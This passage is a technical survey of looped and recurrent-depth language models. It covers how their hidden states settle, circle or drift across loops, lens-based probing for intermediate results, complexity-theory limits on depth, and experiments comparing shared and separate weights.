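Geiping and colleagues also measured how far each state was from the state after 128 loops, which they treated as an approximate end point. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so only an early drop is a sign of settling. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used the same measure in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* and found that Ouro's state kept drifting even though its steps kept shrinking.

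### Points, circles and drifts in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues plotted the trajectories of Huginn's hidden states for individual tokens, mostly along the first six principal directions. The states for simple tokens, such as the pieces of the name "Goethe" in a trivia question, moved to a point and stayed there. In a word problem about a woman who makes a 3-egg omelette every morning, the state for "3" circled. The states for "makes" and "thinks" also circled. In a request for help making a bomb, from a user who felt wronged by someone at school, the state for "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction.

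Geiping and colleagues suggest that the circles may help the model do arithmetic, since ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic sometimes develop periodic patterns. They also suggest that the model could use a drift to count loops. They did not test either idea.

The hidden states for the important parts of a question and the start of the reply took the most loops to settle. Training used the same number of loops for every token in a text, so these differences developed without direct training.

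Geiping and colleagues started the loop from up to five random states. For each token they plotted, the trajectories from these states all ended at the same point or in the same circle or drift. Starting from the previous token's final state saved one or two loops on average. Both results fit path independence, but the plots cover only a few tokens and starting states.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) tested the starting state on a larger scale by adding random noise to it at the last token of the prompt in eight models. Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo-2 receive the prompt again at every loop. They produced about as many refusals and broken answers as without noise, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. Ouro and LoopUS, a converted Qwen3 model, receive the prompt only once, and noise four times as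 large as the state made them write broken text or fluent text about something else.

The wording of the answers still changed in the models with input injection. At the highest noise level, their overlap with the noise-free answers was between 0.39 and 0.77, where 1 means identical. A small remaining difference in the state can change one token, which then affects the rest of the text.

Circles and drifts appear to be rare. Blayney and colleagues classified the trajectories of all tokens in the GSM8K test set over 128 loops. Only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The figure was 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots.

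These figures probably understate how often states circle. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as settled if the cosine between its state and its final state was at least 0.95 in at least 90% of the loops examined, so a state can circle within about 18 degrees of its final direction and still count as settled. They chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them.

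### Looking for an intermediate result

If Huginn reasons step by step inside its loop, it might compute an intermediate result before the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such intermediate results in problems with two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer and ran it for 16 loops. Huginn solved 19% of the 2,000 problems.

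They decoded the state after each of the loop's four layers in two ways. The logit lens applies only the final normalisation and the table that converts a state into token probabilities. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two closing layers.

The results depended on both the layer and the lens. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output differs because both the next loop and the closing layers have to use it. Someone who used only one lens on one layer could conclude that the loop contained no arithmetic.

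They then chose 67 problems that the model had solved, in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. For each loop, they recorded the rank of both digits among the predicted tokens. Both digits rose quickly and together, and the final answer generally ranked higher, whereas step-by-step reasoning should make the intermediate result rise first. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth loop. This could mean that the model revised its answer using the intermediate result, but Lu and colleagues did not investigate this.

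The comparison token was "the", which is a weak control because all digits may rise in a prompt that calls for a number. Comparing the 6 with an unrelated digit would have shown whether the rise was specific to the 6. The calculation could also have happened within a single loop, which has four layers, or in a form that neither lens can decode.

Lu and colleagues also ran Huginn on GSM8K without letting it write out its reasoning. It scored 3.1% with four loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. When it could write out its steps, it scored 38.1% with 64 loops under the more lenient scoring. They found limited evidence of step-by-step hidden reasoning, but say their methods can't rule it out.

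### Small steps within a loop and large ones between blocks

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied a 12-layer model with three recurrent blocks, about the size of GPT-2. Layer 4 repeats by itself, then layers 5 and 6 repeat together, then layer 7 repeats by itself. The other layers run once.

Within each block, the steps shrank rapidly over the first five to ten loops. Late in training, the cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned roughly 50 to 60 degrees from the one before. Pappone and colleagues describe the path as a spiral of small refinements.

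They found that the jump from the end of one block to the start of the next was much longer than the average step within a loop. This supports their distinction between fine changes within blocks and coarse changes between them, but the ratio of the jump to the average step depends partly on the method. Because the steps shrink, running a block longer lowers the average step and raises the ratio. Each block also receives fresh random noise, which may account for part of the jump.

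Their stopping rule uses the change between successive steps, which they call acceleration:

a(t) = ‖Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1)‖, where Δ(t) = s(t + 1) − s(t).

The loop stops when a(t) falls below a threshold twice in a row. Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting text. A rule based on step size made predictions much worse at the higher threshold. Comparing successive predictions, as Geiping and colleagues do, preserved quality but was slower because it requires decoding after every loop.

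Pappone and colleagues say that acceleration falls when the curve of the spiral becomes steady. However, if two successive steps have the same length d and their cosine is c, the acceleration is d√(2 − 2c). For the cosines they report, this is between 0.84d and d, so acceleration is almost as large as the step. The advantage over step size may therefore come partly from requiring two small values in a row. The rule also can't detect a state drifting in a straight line at constant speed, because its acceleration is zero.

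### A fixed point for every layer

Blayney and colleagues examined the states between the layers of a loop as well as those at its end. They tested Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, the Llama model that McLeish and colleagues converted, and the 770-million-parameter Parcae on 256 GSM8K problems with their solutions. In every model except Ouro, each layer's output quickly approached its own fixed point.

A loop with two layers shows how this works. The first layer halves a number and the second adds 3. Starting from 0, the first layer outputs 0, 1.5 and 2.25, approaching 3, and the second outputs 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. Once the loop has settled, each layer still changes the state, but the changes are the same on every pass: the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6. This may be why Lu and colleagues decoded such different words from neighbouring layers.

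Attention patterns also settle across loops. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a layer's attention from one loop to the next is at most a constant times the change in its input. Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was more similar to its own pattern in other loops than to the patterns of other layers. This was true even of Ouro, although its patterns drifted in much longer runs.

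### Stages that recur in every loop

In an ordinary transformer, layers at different depths tend to do different work. Early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers produce the states from which a simple classifier can best answer questions, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. A looped model could go through these stages once over its whole run or repeat them in every loop.

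Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. Their Mixing Score is the entropy of a token's attention divided by the maximum entropy possible at that position, averaged over the tokens. If a token can attend to four tokens and divides its attention equally between two, it scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. They then correlated the layer scores from one loop, plus any opening and closing layers, with those from an ordinary model.

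| Looped model | Reaches a fixed point | Ordinary model for comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama | yes | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | yes | Parcae trained with one loop | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | no | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | yes | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The converted Llama inherited its layers from an ordinary model, so its high correlation is not surprising. Parcae and Ouro were trained from scratch, so their results are better evidence that looped training tends to produce the usual stages within each loop. The larger Ouro goes through these stages twice per loop because its designers made it by duplicating the smaller model's layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues report similar recurring patterns in looped models and in models that grow during training by duplicating middle layers.

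Ouro has no separate closing layers, so each loop ends with a state that is ready to predict a token. The early layers of the next loop change that state into a different form, and the accuracy of decoded answers falls before rising again.

Huginn settles without showing the usual stages. Blayney and colleagues attribute the missing stages to Huginn's repeated normalisation, which prevents the very large activations associated with those stages in other models. When they removed such activations from the converted Llama by setting the output of part of its second layer to zero, its stages no longer resembled those of ordinary Llama. That part of the layer may have other functions too, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

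Huginn's loops still improve its hidden states. Simple classifiers trained to answer science questions from those states became much more accurate over the first ten loops or so, then their accuracy levelled off.

### Has the calculation finished?

When the state stops changing, the model may have finished its calculation, as in the hand-worked graph after five iterations. But the state may also settle because of how the block is built, and then later loops do nothing even if the model hasn't solved the problem.

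Convergence alone can't distinguish these explanations. Blayney and colleagues found that untrained, randomly initialised networks with input injection also reached fixed points under most arrangements of normalisation. Huginn's states settle on nearly every GSM8K token, yet about 95% of its answers are wrong when it doesn't write out its reasoning.

Olszowiec and colleagues found little sign that harder problems take longer to settle, as they generally should if settling marked the end of a calculation. Between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, the share of tokens that settled changed by less than three percentage points in every model. In arithmetic, though, Huginn's top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

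They also recorded the loop after which a token's top prediction never changed. In six of the eight models, this was the first loop for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers. Later loops mostly increased the top token's lead. Huginn's predictions settled more gradually, with 33% fixed after the first loop and 90% after eight to 11 of its 16 loops.

Later loops matter more than these averages suggest. The smaller Thinking version of Ouro solved most OlympiadBench problems with four loops but almost none with one. Even if the first loop settles 89% of tokens, 110 tokens in a 1,000-token solution can still change, and one wrong token may make the answer wrong. When a prompt contained the answer to its question, Ouro 1.4B's last-layer attention to that answer increased 16-fold within two loops.

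Removing loops is therefore a better test of whether they matter. Jin and colleagues removed loops from their fine-tuned Huginn and found that a token's later loops can improve predictions for the tokens that follow, even when they no longer improve the token's own prediction. Loops beyond the 32nd added almost nothing.

To vary how strongly the state settles, Blayney and colleagues replaced the learned factors that carry the old state forward in a 140-million-parameter Parcae with one fixed number, ρ. They trained separate models with different values of ρ and at most 16 loops, then ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the state, stages and predictions all remained steady. Stability kept predictions from getting worse in long runs, but predictions can stay steady either because the block has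 finished its calculation or because it has stopped doing anything useful.

Another test would be to disturb a state after it has settled. Bansal and colleagues did this with maze solvers, which rebuilt the correct path, so their later iterations could still compute when needed. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise only at the start of the loop, so their experiment doesn't show whether a language model can recover late in a run.

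A more precise experiment would use activation patching, which replaces an intermediate result during the run. While Huginn computes 2 × 3 + 1, researchers could replace the part of its state that encodes 6 with the part that encodes 8 when it computes 2 × 4 + 1. If the answer changed from 7 to 9, the model must have been using the intermediate result. Repeating the swap at later loops would show when the answer stops depending on it. Lu and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

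## Is a longer run anything more than a deeper network?

The most serious objection to the idea that looping adds anything is that any run of T iterations unrolls into an ordinary network with T copies of the block, which performs the same operations and computes the same function. A 100,004-layer network with the right weights could do everything the maze solver did in its 20,000 iterations. A looped network that solves a harder problem by running longer is therefore only a deeper network than the one used in training.

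*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) points out that a looped transformer unrolled to a fixed depth is a special case of an ordinary transformer. But the looped network can go deeper by reusing its weights, where an ordinary network would need new ones, so one finite rule generates a different computation graph for every number of iterations T.

Theorists call this property uniformity, and it restricts what the networks can compute. If we could choose a separate network for every input length, then for any yes-or-no question about whole numbers, some family of networks would answer it, because the network for length n could have the answer for n built in as a constant. This is true even of questions that no computer program can answer. Requiring one set of weights to serve every length rules this out.

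Training at a small T also determines the behaviour at a large T, as defenders of looping can point out, because the weights don't change afterwards. But the training loss measures only the outputs at small T, so it doesn't select for the behaviour at large T. The addition networks that Kuo and colleagues trained all generated a graph for longer sums, but only some of those graphs worked well.

Some properties also exist only for a network that can keep applying the same rule. Anil and colleagues note that without weight tying, it is meaningless to ask how a network behaves in the limit of large depth. A stack of separate layers ends, so it can't settle, cycle or be path-independent in their sense.

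### Depth that grows with the input

A longer input gives a fixed-depth transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more sequential steps. The network can therefore solve only highly parallel problems, those in the complexity class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length, where each gate counts its active inputs and compares the count with a threshold.

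A TC⁰ circuit can count the 1s in a string and check whether the count is even, so the running sums in the deep-thinking experiments belong to TC⁰ at every length, as does binary addition. The convolutional networks needed more depth for longer strings because their filters reach only neighbouring positions. Success on these tasks shows what training can find, but it doesn't show that a looped network can compute something that no fixed-depth network can.

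Following a shuffle is probably harder. Suppose five cups go through a long series of rearrangements and the network has to give their final order. Counting the rearrangements isn't enough, because their sequence can change the result. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for every length.

A little extra depth is enough because rearrangements can be combined in pairs. Eight become four, then two, then one, so combining 1,024 takes ten rounds. The shuffle is an example of recognising a regular language, a pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check by reading one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a single looped transformer can recognise any such language by repeating eight layers about log₂ n times on an input of n symbols, then running nine final layers.

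In this construction, sharing weights roughly doubles the depth. For 1,024 symbols, the looped network runs through 89 layers, while a network with separate weights needs 45. Separate layers can each have their stage number built in, but the loop must compute on every pass which positions should be active. It must also erase its intermediate values so they don't interfere with the next pass.

Their construction for graph connectivity resembles the one Yang and colleagues analyse, but each loop doubles the reach instead of tripling it. The state records, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most a certain length connects them. Each loop joins two known paths that meet at a vertex. In the eight-node example from the first section, the first loop finds the two-step path from A to C, the second finds the four-step path from A to G, and the third reaches H, whereas marking neighbours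 took five iterations.

More width doesn't substitute for this growth. A fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input, and also if it writes a chain of thought whose length is proportional only to log n.

The same theorems give the objection some support. For connectivity, 32 layers are enough for graphs with up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion. The network also needs n³ blank positions for a graph with n vertices, or about two million for 128 vertices, so memory would limit the graph size long before depth did. Anyone who knows the largest input size in advance can, in principle, choose a fixed depth that suffices, so a loop has a theoretical advantage only when the input size has no such limit.

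Logarithmic looping has its own limits. Under a standard conjecture, it can't solve problems such as finding the output of an arbitrary circuit.

### A program in the input

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose the weights of a nine-layer transformer by hand so that it acts as a small computer when its output is fed back as its input. The weights stay the same in every loop, but the number of loops can vary. The input contains a program, a memory and a scratchpad for the current step.

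The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line c, and otherwise it continues with the next line. With unlimited memory, this instruction can express any program.

Each pass through the nine layers carries out one instruction.

1. Attention finds the line that the program counter points to and copies it to the scratchpad.
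2. Attention fetches the two numbers that the line refers to.
3. The feed-forward layers subtract one from the other.
4. The result goes back into memory.
5. The program counter moves to line c or to the next line.

The following program multiplies 4 by 3. The total starts at 0 and the counter at 3.

| Line | Operation | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract −4 from the total | 2 |
| 2 | Subtract 1 from the counter | 4 (the end) if the counter is now 0, otherwise 3 |
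| 3 | Subtract 0 from 0 | 1 |

The total rises to 4, 8 and then 12, and the run ends after eight passes, or 72 layers. If the counter starts at 100, the same weights need 299 passes, or 2,691 layers, and the total reaches 400. A network unrolled to eight passes would stop at 12 in both cases. The example illustrates how the loop works, but it doesn't prove that multiplication needs a loop, since a shallow circuit can multiply without repeated addition.

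The weights of this transformer contain an interpreter and nothing about multiplication. The procedure comes from the input, so the same block would do something else with a different program. Giannou and colleagues also design 13-layer loops that invert matrices, carry out power iteration or train a small neural network. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network without attention, so attention isn't required.

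Even here, one set of weights can't handle inputs of every size. The transformer's width has to grow with the logarithm of the input length because each position needs an address, so a given width limits the size of the program and memory. The width doesn't limit the number of loops, but a machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so a run that never ends must eventually repeat itself.

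### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Giannou and colleagues warn that their method of choosing weights has nothing in common with how developers train language models.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the gap for shuffles by training ordinary transformers, without shared weights, to follow up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. They recorded the most rearrangements each network could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Among networks with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their construction with separate weights. By the fitted line, six layers can follow about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 313. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven rearrangements.

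Training can therefore find solutions that use depth nearly as efficiently as the theory allows. But these figures come from the best run at each size, and the experiment didn't include looped networks, so it doesn't show how often training finds a single block that works at every length.

The unrolling argument has a similar gap, because training on bit strings never gave the feed-forward networks the repeated block that would have extrapolated. Comparing networks of equal depth can show how much sharing weights helps training.

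### A few layers looped against many separate ones

Saunshi and colleagues made such comparisons on several tasks. In one, a network added up to 32 three-digit numbers. In another, it read 256 letters, found the previous occurrence of the last letter, moved to the letter after that, and repeated this for up to 32 hops. Guessing gives the right final letter a quarter of the time.

| Task | Separate layers | One layer, looped to the same depth | One layer, run once |
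|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers, depth 12 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| 32 hops, depth 6 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 49.0% |

These tasks need depth, but the layers hardly need to differ. The second task also shows that a loop need not correspond to one step of the obvious procedure. The network can't make 32 hops one at a time in six loops, so it presumably combines them, as in the shuffle.

They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The baseline was a model with 24 separate layers and a billion parameters. In the table, lower perplexity is better, and the other columns give accuracy in percent. Closed-book questions test memorised facts, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The last column covers tiny puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?"

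| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Variable puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

A four-layer model looped six times recovers about half of the 24-layer model's gains over an unlooped four-layer model in perplexity and memorised facts. On the variable puzzles, it beats the 24-layer model by more than nine points. The advantage of looping is less consistent on maths problems. Twelve layers looped twice beat the 24-layer model, but a version with as many parameters that loops only its middle layers scored 28.3%.

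Since the depth is equal, the lead on variable puzzles must come from the weights that training found when layers had to share them. The puzzles involve at most one link between variables, so they hardly need 24 layers.

A further experiment by Saunshi and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a model with 24 separate layers and no loop, adding a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. After training, the weights of neighbouring groups pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or more. The model scored 57.2% on the variable puzzles and 36.4% on maths problems, compared with 47.5% and 29.3% without the penalty, and its perplexity hardly changed. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the puzzle score fell to 42.5%. Much of the apparent benefit of looping may therefore come from having similar layers, which a fixed graph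 can also have.

Saunshi and colleagues also prove a converse to the unrolling argument, that a single layer looped L times can reproduce a network of L different layers. The looped layer contains all the original layers side by side and keeps a count that selects the right one on each pass. This saves no parameters if all L layers differ, but it shows that each kind of network can be rewritten as the other. So the deep network isn't the more fundamental description just because a loop can be unrolled into one, though the loop is the shorter description when the layers repeat.

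All these models ran for the number of loops used in training, so the comparisons leave aside what happens when a network runs longer.

### Images and mazes at equal depth

The closest match between looped and unlooped networks comes from Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*. They trained three kinds of network on four collections of images, at a range of depths, with either shared or separate weights in the middle layers. Accuracy changed with depth in nearly the same way whether the weights were shared or separate, even where it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a 15-layer looped network with 12 million parameters did almost exactly as well as a 15-layer feed-forward one with 31 million.

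The networks also had similar intermediate outputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the four blocks in a 19-layer feed-forward network, and of each of the four iterations in its looped counterpart. Test accuracy rose with each step, from 81.6% to 86.9% to 89.8% to 90.6% in the feed-forward network and from 82.3% to 87.5% to 89.4% to 90.3% in the looped one.

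In the looped networks, the same filter responded to simple textures on early iterations and to more complex patterns on later ones, so its function depended on the state it received as well as on its weights. People often suppose that image networks divide this work between layers, with filters for edges in the early layers and filters for objects in the late ones.

Networks with and without shared weights also performed about equally on mazes at equal depth. Among 20-layer networks with filters that cover a wider area, those with shared weights solved 95.2% of 9×9 mazes and those without solved 95.0%. All networks in this paper were tested at their training depth, on mazes of the size they had trained on.

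*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, by several of the same researchers, changed both conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that 44-layer looped networks solved 29.7% of mazes larger than those in training, while feed-forward networks of the same depth solved 22.5%. The unrolling objection fits the results well at a fixed depth and on familiar problems. Looped networks did better on harder problems, and on bit strings their advantage became much larger once the loop ran past its training depth, which a network of separate layers can't do without new weights.

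### The rule and the route

People who say a network's capability lies in its "dynamics" may mean the trajectory, which is the particular sequence of states in a run. They may instead mean the update rule and its attractors, the fixed points or cycles that nearby states move towards.

An iterated rule can reach the same answer through different intermediate values. For example, the rule s → (s + x/s)/2 approaches the square root of x from any positive start. For x = 2, starting from 1 gives 1.5, 1.417 and 1.414, while starting from 10 gives 5.1, 2.746, 1.737, 1.444, 1.415 and 1.414. The rule would still converge to the same root if someone replaced s with 7 halfway through. Another solver could reach the same number by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

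The path-independent networks that Anil and colleagues trained behave this way, giving correct answers from every start they tried and, in one maze network, with two different solvers. Their ability can't depend on any particular trajectory, because they still solve the problem when a different one is used. The trajectories share the same rule and end point. With input injection, the weights and the input define both, so every attractor exists before the first iteration.

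A more general reason to prefer the rule is that it is the only thing common to all the problems a capability covers. Each problem has its own trajectory, and the states that lead to the solution of one maze are no use for the next.

This brings the trajectory account closer to the parameter account, but they still differ. As the rule x → ax + 1/2 in the first section showed, the weights determine the attractors only through repetition, so someone who studied a single pass of the block could miss them. The starting point can also affect the outcome, as it did for HRM on Sudoku.

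### When the state holds partial results

The strongest argument that the trajectory matters comes from computations that build an answer from intermediate results. Consider a rule that turns the pair (k, p) into (k − 1, k × p) and leaves the pair unchanged once k is 0. From (5, 1) it gives (4, 5), (3, 20), (2, 60), (1, 120) and (0, 120), so it has computed 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Changing the 20 to 21 makes the run end at (0, 126), because later steps don't correct the error. Every pair (0, p) is a fixed point, and the intermediate results determine which one the run reaches.

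In several of the networks above, the rule and the original problem don't determine the answer without the current state. If someone raised the total in the multiplication program from 8 to 9 after the fourth pass, Giannou and colleagues' computer would finish at 13. In Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity network, a false path in the table would stay there, because the rule only adds paths. In the trained Sokoban agent, editing the plans changed the agent's moves.

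How much this supports the trajectory depends on whether the network can redo lost work. The maze solvers with input injection rebuilt the correct path after Bansal and colleagues erased their state, so a partial result saves them time but isn't essential. The multiplication program can't recover this way because its counter has already gone down and no copy of its original value remains.

Even there, the run depends only on the current contents of the state, not on how they were produced. If the computer starts at line 1 with a total of 8 and a counter of 1, it reaches 12 in two passes, without running the six passes that normally come first.
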